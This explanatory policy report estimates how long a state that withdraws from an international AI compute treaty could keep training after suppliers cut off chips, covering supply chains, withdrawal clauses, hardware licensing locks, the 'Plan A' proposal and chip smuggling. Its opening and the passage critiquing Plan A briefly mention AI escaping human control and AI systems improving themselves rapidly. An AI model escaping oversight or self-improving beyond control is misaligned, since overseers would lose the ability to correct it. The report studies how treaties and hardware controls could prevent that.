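# Cutting off chips after a state leaves an AI treaty: how long could it keep training?

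## What a breakout sprint needs and who supplies it

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. They mainly fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control. Any such agreement has to deal with a state that signs, then later leaves and races to build more capable AI. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that a few companies make and most countries import, so an obvious response is to stop selling them to that state. How long could it keep improving its AI without new chips?

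Suppose a state gives notice that it is leaving the treaty, sends the inspectors home and starts a large training run in a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It stops receiving chips, including a shipment due that month, as well as memory and chipmaking machines. It also loses access to foreign cloud computing and to the engineers who service its existing chipmaking machines. The training run continues because it uses chips that are already installed.

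The withdrawing state is the state that leaves the AI treaty. A breakout sprint is its all-out effort to advance its AI before others can stop or overtake it. The cutoff is the halt in supplies to that state, and the supplier coalition is the group of states and firms whose joint refusal to supply it makes the cutoff work.

No treaty of this kind is in force. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for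 a 2025 book on AI risk, would cut non-members off from AI chips and the means of making them. Any estimate of what happens after a state withdraws therefore rests on proposals, experience with American export controls since October 2022, and chip counts that analysts derive from company accounts and trade records. The export controls are the closest precedent, but an imperfect one, because China kept buying weaker chips legally for much of that time.

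### What the computing power is for

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that counts the world's AI hardware, divides developers' use of these chips into research, training and inference. Training means feeding a model enormous amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Research experiments are often small training runs, which engineers use to find out what works before they commit to a big one.

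Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored facility. As of mid-2026, the largest run of publicly known size was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit.

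How long a run takes follows from a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to price training. Rearranged for time, it reads:

seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a real job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 30% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the example would pass the 10^24 limit in under ten hours and match Grok 4 in about six and a half months. Sixteen H100s would need almost seven years to reach the limit. A withdrawing state with a big data centre would break the treaty's central rule on the first day, even if it received no more chips.

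The final run is also the smaller part of the work. Denain and Wu put it at roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Three companies are a small sample to plan from, but the figures suggest that a state in a sprint would have some slack, since it could move chips from experiments and ordinary users to one enormous run. It could do that only once, however, and it would give up the experiments that teach its engineers how to make such a run succeed.

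States own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips equal to about 2.3 H100e. The conversion relies on paper specifications and leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality. It therefore probably overstates the performance of the chips an isolated state would have to rely on. In its study of the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI expects real performance to fall short of the H100e figure because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

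### The supply chain, from design to data centre

American companies design most of the important AI chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies with tens of thousands of employees take a year or longer to design a cutting-edge chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Their engineers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. A finished design is also tailored to one factory's manufacturing process, so a state that stole Nvidia's files could not simply make the chips at home.

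A sprint also needs chipmaking machines. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, according to the commentary at If Anyone Builds It. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength. ASML leads there too, ahead of Nikon and Canon of Japan. A factory with only DUV machines can still produce fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this lowers output, raises costs and makes errors more likely. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, works this way. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process in mass production packs about half as many transistors into a given area as the process used for Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Chip factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and most of these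 come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the leading processors, known as logic dies. Epoch AI puts its share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including the cheap chips in televisions, at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC at 5.4%. The 90% figure is the better guide here because it covers only advanced fabrication.

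High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets data to a fast processor quickly enough to keep it busy, by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, 33% and 18% respectively (the figures are rounded). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three are effectively sold out and that the shortage looks set to last through 2027. A maker that refused to supply one buyer would therefore lose little revenue, because others would take the memory. After American controls closed the Chinese market to HBM at the end of 2024, four American chip designers were soon buying nearly the whole supply.

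The processor and memory must then be packaged into one device, a step TSMC also dominates. Its packaging method, CoWoS, sets the dies side by side on a thin silicon layer of dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, because most advanced logic went into phones, PCs and similar products. A coalition that policed memory and packaging would therefore disrupt little besides AI. It is less clear how scarce packaging still is. Epoch AI saw the shortage easing during 2025, while TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described it in April as persisting.

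Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic die is fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging, when the memory is attached, happens about 8 weeks before. A state that makes its own processors but imports its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could therefore keep finishing chips for roughly two months after the last HBM delivery, plus however long its HBM stockpile lasted.

Finished chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling. Frontier training connects tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle when a weak network delivers data late. Nvidia and Broadcom, both American, lead in networking chips for AI, and Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the servers. More companies can do this work than can make HBM, and a determined state could probably find substitutes.

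The servers need buildings and a lot of electricity, typically about twice the rated draw of the chips alone. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. These sites vary enormously in size. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The buildings and power stations are on the state's own territory, so it would still have them after a cutoff.

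A developer in the withdrawing state that relied on a foreign cloud, however, could lose its computing power in an afternoon if the provider closed its account. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes.

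*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Belfield places the key companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Germany arguably belongs on the list too, since Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. Having so few countries makes a coalition easier to assemble, but it also makes each member hard to replace. If South Korea kept selling, the withdrawing state would have access to most of the world's HBM. If the withdrawing state were one of these countries, the coalition would have to manage without whatever that state makes.

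### Chips outlast the deliveries

A cutoff stops the yearly flow of new computing power from abroad but leaves the stock already installed running. Chips aren't used up the way fuel is, so the state can keep using the ones it has until they break.

Chip companies worldwide had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that around 16 million of these were in operation, allowing three months for installation. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. At a steady growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's deliveries make up 60% of the total ever delivered, and the latest two years' make up 84%.

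Suppose the withdrawing state and a rival start with equal computing power, and the rival's purchases keep pace with the world's. A year after the cutoff, the rival has 2.5 times as much computing power as the withdrawing state, and after two years more than six times as much. Breakdowns aside, the withdrawing state still has all the computing power it had when it left, so its training runs go no slower than before. But its computing power has stopped growing, and frontier developers have come to depend on growth. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in their largest language-model runs has risen about fivefold a year since 2020.

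Chipmaking machines are also a stock, but a factory can use them to produce new chips for many years, while an AI chip is typically used for only a few. This is why the commentary at If Anyone Builds It recommends stricter limits on selling equipment than on selling chips. The most worrying case, according to the commentary, is a state that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry as a member in good standing, and then leaves.

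A treaty could avoid much of the problem by destroying existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members decommissioned these chips and the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They choose instead to keep the chips under monitoring so people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to stop a rogue state. Under any treaty that does the same, a state that withdraws still has working chips.

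### Two meanings of "stall"

Whether a stockpiled chip's age matters depends on what everyone else is running, since an H100 will do the same arithmetic in 2030 as it did in 2023. Belfield argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones obsolete within years or even months. This is true of a company that has to keep up with competitors, but not necessarily of other chip owners.

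There are two kinds of stall to predict: an absolute stall, in which the state's own AI stops improving at a useful pace, and a relative stall, in which it still improves but falls further behind its rivals' AI. Based on the arithmetic above, a cutoff could cause a relative stall fairly soon in an open race. This is much less certain under a treaty, because the rivals have agreed to pause development. A withdrawing state might pull ahead of them even with ageing chips, and would keep its lead until they resumed development.

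An absolute stall could take much longer, because better methods can substitute for more chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a state would get three times as much out of the same chips after a year. A state working alone would probably progress more slowly, since the trend reflects the work of researchers worldwide on a fast-growing stock of chips, but even a fraction of that pace would delay the stall.

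Which event matters depends on what the coalition fears. If it mainly wants to avoid being overtaken, a relative stall may be enough. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone. On that view, a state that is far behind but still improving remains a threat.

To estimate how long a withdrawing state could keep going, one has to work out, in this order:

1. which supplies stop, and how soon after the state gives notice;
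2. how much still gets through by smuggling, resale or a supplier's defection (leakage);
3. how much computing power the state would still control on its own territory;
4. what share of those chips fails beyond repair each year (attrition);
5. how many new chips it could make at home, for which China is the best-documented case;
6. how the answer changes between states that make chips and states that import them;
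7. when capability gains would stall, in either sense, once better methods and whatever the state can learn from others' published work and models (diffusion) come into the reckoning.

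## Setting out the cutoff: what stops, and how soon

Two analysts' estimates of a withdrawing state's computing power could differ more than twofold just because one analyst assumes a surprise exit and the other assumes a year's notice, so it helps to write down the scenario before estimating.

The scenario needs dates for when the state gives notice, when its treaty obligations end, when each kind of supply stops, and when the loss starts to have an effect. The last two can be months apart. A chip factory might lose its foreign service engineers in a day but not need them until a machine breaks down the following spring.

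The analyst also needs a count of the chips the state will have once deliveries end:

starting compute = (chips running at notice + chips bought but not yet installed + chips bought during the notice period) × share left working

According to Epoch AI's figures, chips awaiting installation at the end of 2025 came to about a quarter of the number already running. If a withdrawing state had the same ratio, and its uninstalled chips were already inside its border, its computing power would rise by about 25% in the three months after the last delivery.

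### The terms of leaving

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. During that year it must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. In practice it would hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100e. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

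A state that kept to these terms would have no chips left to train on. The question is therefore how long a state could keep training if it gave notice but kept its chips, or gave no notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, and that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work.

The draft also leaves an awkward gap, because a state that has given notice of withdrawal remains a member for 12 months. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Read literally, the draft would let a departing state keep buying chips during that year, though under inspection and with a duty to give them up at the end. Chipmaking equipment is harder to get because each sale needs the consensus of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China,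 which must weigh the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

Withdrawal terms in other treaties vary considerably. The Chemical Weapons Convention (US State Department text) requires a state to give 90 days' notice and describe the events behind its decision. Under the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, and the state need not give a reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months for an AI treaty. That is fairly short, since about 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were four months or less.

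Finke has a different worry, that a country that never signed could acquire enough chips to match the leading members and begin building a data centre to house them. Members would then need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke sets the notice period at four months. That suits members who want to be able to leave quickly, but a coalition that wants time to dismantle a leaver's hardware would be better served by twelve months. Negotiators would probably have to trade one aim against the other.

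North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason not to put much weight on either number. That treaty requires three months' notice. According to the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after refusing a special inspection, and suspended its withdrawal that June. One day of the notice period remained. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December 2002 and declared on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving with immediate effect. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) explain that North Korea justified this by arguing that all but one day of its notice had already run in 1993.

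Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but that did not stop the weapons programme. An AI treaty could close this loophole by making a suspended notice lapse, which Article XV does not do. It would be harder to stop a state from expelling the inspectors before announcing its exit. An analyst should probably include at least one scenario in which the coalition's only warning is the inspectors' departure.

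### What a notice period is worth

A notice period gives the coalition time to draft licence rules, find other buyers for cancelled orders, bring engineers home and persuade hesitant suppliers to join. The withdrawing state can use the same months to stock up on chips, memory and spare parts, train its own technicians, and copy its models and data home from foreign clouds.

Who gains more depends mainly on whether suppliers stop selling at the start of the notice period or at the end. If they wait until the end, and the state's purchases merely keep pace with the recent world trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, its stock of chips grows like this:

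| Notice period | Example | Growth in chips during notice |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Chemical Weapons Convention | 25% |
| 4 months | Finke's recommendation | 36% |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues' draft, Outer Space Treaty | 150% |

A state that planned to leave would try to buy chips faster than the trend, but the trend comes from an open race, and a treaty would probably slow it. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly world production of AI chips at enough to replace ageing ones and allow modest growth, so that nobody could build up a stockpile before leaving. With a tight cap, a year's notice might add only a few per cent to the state's stock. Without one, a long notice period in which sales continue could easily do the coalition more harm than good.

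### The timetable of losses

No cutoff this broad has ever happened, so the times below are rough judgements based on how each trade works. They run from the day the coalition acts, which may be before or after the state legally leaves the treaty.

| Supply | Stops within | Starts to hurt within | Main legal instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud accounts and access to foreign models | Hours to days | Hours to days | Sanctions; the provider's own terms |
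| Chips, memory and servers | Days to weeks | About three months, as the last deliveries go into service | Export licences; US foreign direct product rule |
| Servicing, spare parts and software for chipmaking machines | Days to weeks | Weeks to months, depending on spares | US limits on what Americans may do; Dutch and Japanese licences |
| New chipmaking machines | Days to weeks | Years | Dutch, Japanese and US licences |

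**Cloud and model access.** A provider can close an account without retrieving anything from abroad. The US president can order American companies to stop serving a foreign state under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and the order can take effect the same day. Export controls fit cloud services less well because governments wrote them mainly for goods that move. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 instead targets the hardware by requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

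A state that leaves the treaty might not lose access to cloud computing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, outsiders could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors would be watching those chips for forbidden training. The members could go further and ban outsiders from renting chips or using hosted models. An analyst who assumes that cloud access ends on the first day is assuming that members would impose this ban immediately.

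**Chips and memory.** The instrument with the longest reach is the foreign direct product rule, part of the American export regulations. It covers goods made entirely outside the United States with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose key equipment came from that technology or software. The maker needs an American licence if the goods are going to a destination, company or use that the rule names. Almost every advanced chip factory contains American machines, so Washington can use the rule to block shipments of Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory stacks.

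The US Commerce Department can usually add a destination to its export controls by publishing a new rule, without waiting for public comments. US rules often let goods already in transit be delivered, which is one reason to allow weeks rather than days for the last shipment to arrive.

**Servicing and parts.** In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens, residents and companies from supporting certain advanced chip production in China without a licence. American toolmakers began pulling engineers out of Chinese factories within days. Machines keep running after the engineers leave, but they drift out of adjustment, wear out parts and miss software updates, so output falls gradually. A factory with plenty of spare parts and experienced local staff might keep going for a long time.

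**New machines.** The Netherlands already required a licence to export ASML's EUV machines, and in September 2023 it extended the requirement to the company's more advanced DUV machines. It added two older models a year later. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. These rules cover many destinations, so neither government would need a new law to refuse exports to a state that had just left the treaty. However, the Dutch rule applies to exports from the European Union, so it would not by itself stop a sale to another EU member. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to some chipmaking machines made abroad, but it exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. A full cutoff of equipment therefore still depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

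Cutting off new machines matters least in the first year, because a factory takes years to build and bring up to full output. It limits what the state can make later.

If the withdrawing state were the United States, the coalition would also have to write some new laws. The foreign direct product rule is American law, and the US government would hardly enforce it against itself. The remaining suppliers would need their own rules to keep their chips and memory from American buyers.

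### Reaching the chips already installed

Everything in the timetable acts on new supplies. Several proposals would also let the coalition switch off chips the state already has.

Chips could be designed to require a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password and unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead describes licences that expire after a set time. If a chip needs a valid licence for any use, whoever issues the licences can shut it down remotely.

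Whether licences can restrain a withdrawing state depends on who issues them. In one version, a licence from any one of several governments is enough. In another, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the licence comes from the government of the country where the chip is meant to operate. Both could help against smugglers or companies, but neither would restrain a withdrawing state, which could license its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which every new chip needs approval from multiple parties to keep running. Belfield describes a similar veto over large training runs, which could begin only once all parties had approved them.

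Longer licences also allow more training after a state leaves. Suppose the data centre from the earlier example, with 100,000 H100s running at 30% utilisation, renews its licences just before the state leaves. With 30-day licences, it could perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP before they expired, nearly 80 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. With one-day licences, it could still perform two and a half times the limit. Shorter licences would reduce the amount of training possible, but any fault in the licensing system would then quickly interrupt ordinary users. An allowance measured in operations has another weakness, because an idle chip keeps its allowance for later.

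A second proposal is a mutual shut-off switch. American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's clusters so that either side could permanently disable the other's clusters. Scher and colleagues offer this as an option for members who worry about withdrawals, but leave it out of their exit terms. Their article on monitoring lists remote deactivation among the methods inspectors may use.

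A state could also agree to put its data centres where a rival can reach them. This is central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. The plan recommends a deal between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, it begins with joint control over the supply of new chips and shared knowledge of where existing ones are. The United States would then build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that this would let each side destroy the other's new computing power without starting a war if the deal collapsed. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.

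Each country would keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that survives the collapse. The plan sizes these reserves to match the balance of power before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The reserve is the key number in this kind of treaty because it would be the withdrawing state's starting compute if everything else went to plan. It also affects who would want to trigger the collapse. By 2040 in the scenario, China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much after mutual destruction.

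Forethought, a research group, doubts that the destruction would happen in time. Plan A lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040, while holding back software improvements. If the deal then failed, AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very fast on that hardware. On the plan's assumptions, progress that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the breach and disable the data centres within days, against a state that had prepared for that. It would also have to be willing to lose its own data centres in return, which Forethought considers the weakest point.

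*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, makes a related complaint. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts will argue about whether a rival's AI work has become dangerous, and the plan has no procedure short of destruction for settling such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that openness about research, combined with the threat of destruction, would still be a big improvement on the present, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case.

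The main reply to the worry about speed is that the siting is meant to make resistance pointless, because a state can't easily defend data centres close to its rival. Forethought suggests strengthening this by keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres abroad, but would prefer to start by limiting hardware, so that there is less to destroy.

How much a delay of a few days matters depends on how advanced AI already is. If AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a few days might be decisive. If the treaty halted development before that point, the withdrawing state would face months of training. A week's delay in shutting down the 100,000-chip data centre would let it complete less than 4% of a training run the size of Grok 4's.

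None of these mechanisms is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most ways of checking compliance needed years of research, and that existing chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state. They were more hopeful about a secure add-on processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such locks and still expected development to take two to five years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that manufacturers would probably build licensing into future chips only if a regulation or treaty required it. Plan A's foreign data centres have only been proposed. Export licences, sanctions and account closures are available now, but they don't stop chips already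 on the state's own territory from running.

### Choices to fix before estimating

Take a state with one million H100e running on the day it decides to leave. Four choices determine most of what follows.

1. **Does it give notice?** If it leaves without warning, it has the million chips plus whatever is waiting for installation, or about 1.25 million within three months. If it gives notice and honours the terms proposed by Scher and colleagues, it has almost none.
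2. **Does it stockpile?** If it gives a year's notice, buys at the recent world trend until the last day and keeps everything, it leaves with 2.5 million running and has about 3.1 million three months later. The analyst should count HBM and spare parts separately, since they prolong domestic production rather than add to the chips already running.
3. **Can anyone disable the installed chips?** With current hardware the default should be no, short of an attack. If half the chips needed foreign licences and the locks held, the 3.1 million would fall to about 1.6 million.
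4. **Which suppliers join, and when?** "The West" is too vague an answer. The analyst should take the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands one at a time and give each a date, because a state that loses its American cloud accounts in January but can buy Korean memory until June is in a very different position from one that loses both at once.

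## Judging how complete the cutoff would be, from past cases

Even if every supplier agrees to stop on the first day, some chips will reach the withdrawing state through middlemen, and a supplier may later resume sales. Governments have cut companies and countries off from chips several times since 2018, and those cases give a rough idea of how many chips get through and how long a target can manage with what it already has.

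### ZTE and Huawei: how long a reserve lasts

On 15 April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had falsely told officials that it was disciplining staff over earlier export violations (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). The ban covered even common electronic parts and commercial software (Wiley, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, 2018). ZTE held little stock, and less than four weeks later it announced that it had ceased its main operations (RCR Wireless, 2018). It probably hadn't run out of most parts, but it couldn't ship a base station with even one chip missing.

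The ban ended almost as abruptly. President Trump signalled in May that he would help ZTE get back into business, and a deal followed in June (Bushell-Embling, 2018, *US formally overturns import ban on ZTE*). ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. American supplies resumed in July, three months after they stopped.

Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, had more time to prepare. The United States began requiring licences for American sales to it in May 2019, but Huawei could still have its own phone processors made at TSMC in Taiwan. Its accounts show inventories rising from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion yuan (roughly $24 billion) a year later. In May 2020 the United States extended the rules to foreign factories that used American technology, with a 120-day grace period for orders already in production, and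 TSMC kept delivering until mid-September.

Huawei then made its processors last by selling fewer phones. It shipped about 240 million in 2019 and roughly 35 million in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling its budget brand, Honor. From late 2020, American licences also eased the shortage by allowing Qualcomm to sell it older 4G processors. Counterpoint Research's tally of phone processors shows Huawei's own designs falling to zero in the third quarter of 2022, two years after TSMC's last delivery. Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with a processor made by SMIC. It had taken about three years to replace what it lost, and the replacement was a generation or two behind the best.

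Both companies needed new chips for every product they sold, whereas a data centre keeps using the same ones. ZTE's four weeks and Huawei's two years are therefore poor guides to how long a state could keep training. They are better guides to how long it could keep making chips with imported memory and spare parts. Huawei is probably the closer comparison there, because a state planning to leave a treaty would have good reason to stock up first.

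### Russia: half the goods at nearly twice the price

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than 30 governments, including those of the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, restricted sales of chips and other electronics to Russia. These restrictions are the closest precedent for a cutoff by a broad coalition of suppliers. Russian weapons makers had reserves of foreign parts, but nobody outside Russia knows how large they were.

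Russia's imports fell sharply in the spring of 2022 and recovered within the year, largely through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's spending on imported parts of the kinds found in its weapons was only about 10% below the level before the invasion. But researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters charged Russian buyers 87% more for controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while their prices to other countries rose 9%. The two findings cover different goods and years, but together they suggest that Russia was getting something like half the quantity it used to.

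Russia's civilian industry suffered first. Missile production continued, but factories built 97% fewer cars in May 2022 than a year earlier, partly because they lacked parts and partly because Western carmakers had left. A state rushing to train AI after leaving the treaty could likewise reserve its scarce chips for training instead of serving ordinary cloud customers.

Half is probably too high for AI chips. Russia mostly needed cheap, common components that thousands of distributors sell. AI accelerators come from a few designers and are sold in servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Some may reach Russia anyway. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published by the business-intelligence company WireScreen in November 2026, identifies several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. These are sales offers,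 though, and the number of chips delivered could be tiny. It probably matters more that the firms are in China, which never joined the coalition.

### AI chips to China: how much gets through

The American controls that began in October 2022 never cut China off from AI chips completely. Nvidia sold nearly $18 billion worth of a weaker chip, the H20, before Washington restricted that too in April 2025. Chinese AI development continued throughout. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more computing power.

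Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e of chips also entered China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, so it leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

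Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, about 282,000 H100e. To account for undetected smuggling, it assumed that authorities and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of the total (a footnote has 60% as the upper end), with a median of 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million H100e, but Epoch AI's estimate for this end is about half that, 530,000, because it also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

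At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it used a wider range of sellers and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The headline estimate combines the two methods.

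The estimate is very uncertain. Two alleged cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the rest went to China. The detection rate also comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The final range is narrower than either method's own because averaging two uncertain numbers lets their errors partly cancel. If both methods are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could easily fall outside that range.

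Two earlier estimates look reassuringly similar:

| Smuggled to China (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

These estimates aren't independent, however. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS one, and half of Epoch AI's method also follows CNAS. Some of the underlying evidence is also weak. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied about 100,000 H100s in stock, but it described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

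Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Sellers would leave such a gap if they hid shipments from Malaysian officials but declared them in China, where selling these chips is legal. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e.

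Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, though. The countries may value goods differently, or one may record where a server came from while the other records its next stop. A customs category for servers also doesn't show which chips are inside. Still, the gap comes from a single transit country, so it makes a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's range look less likely.

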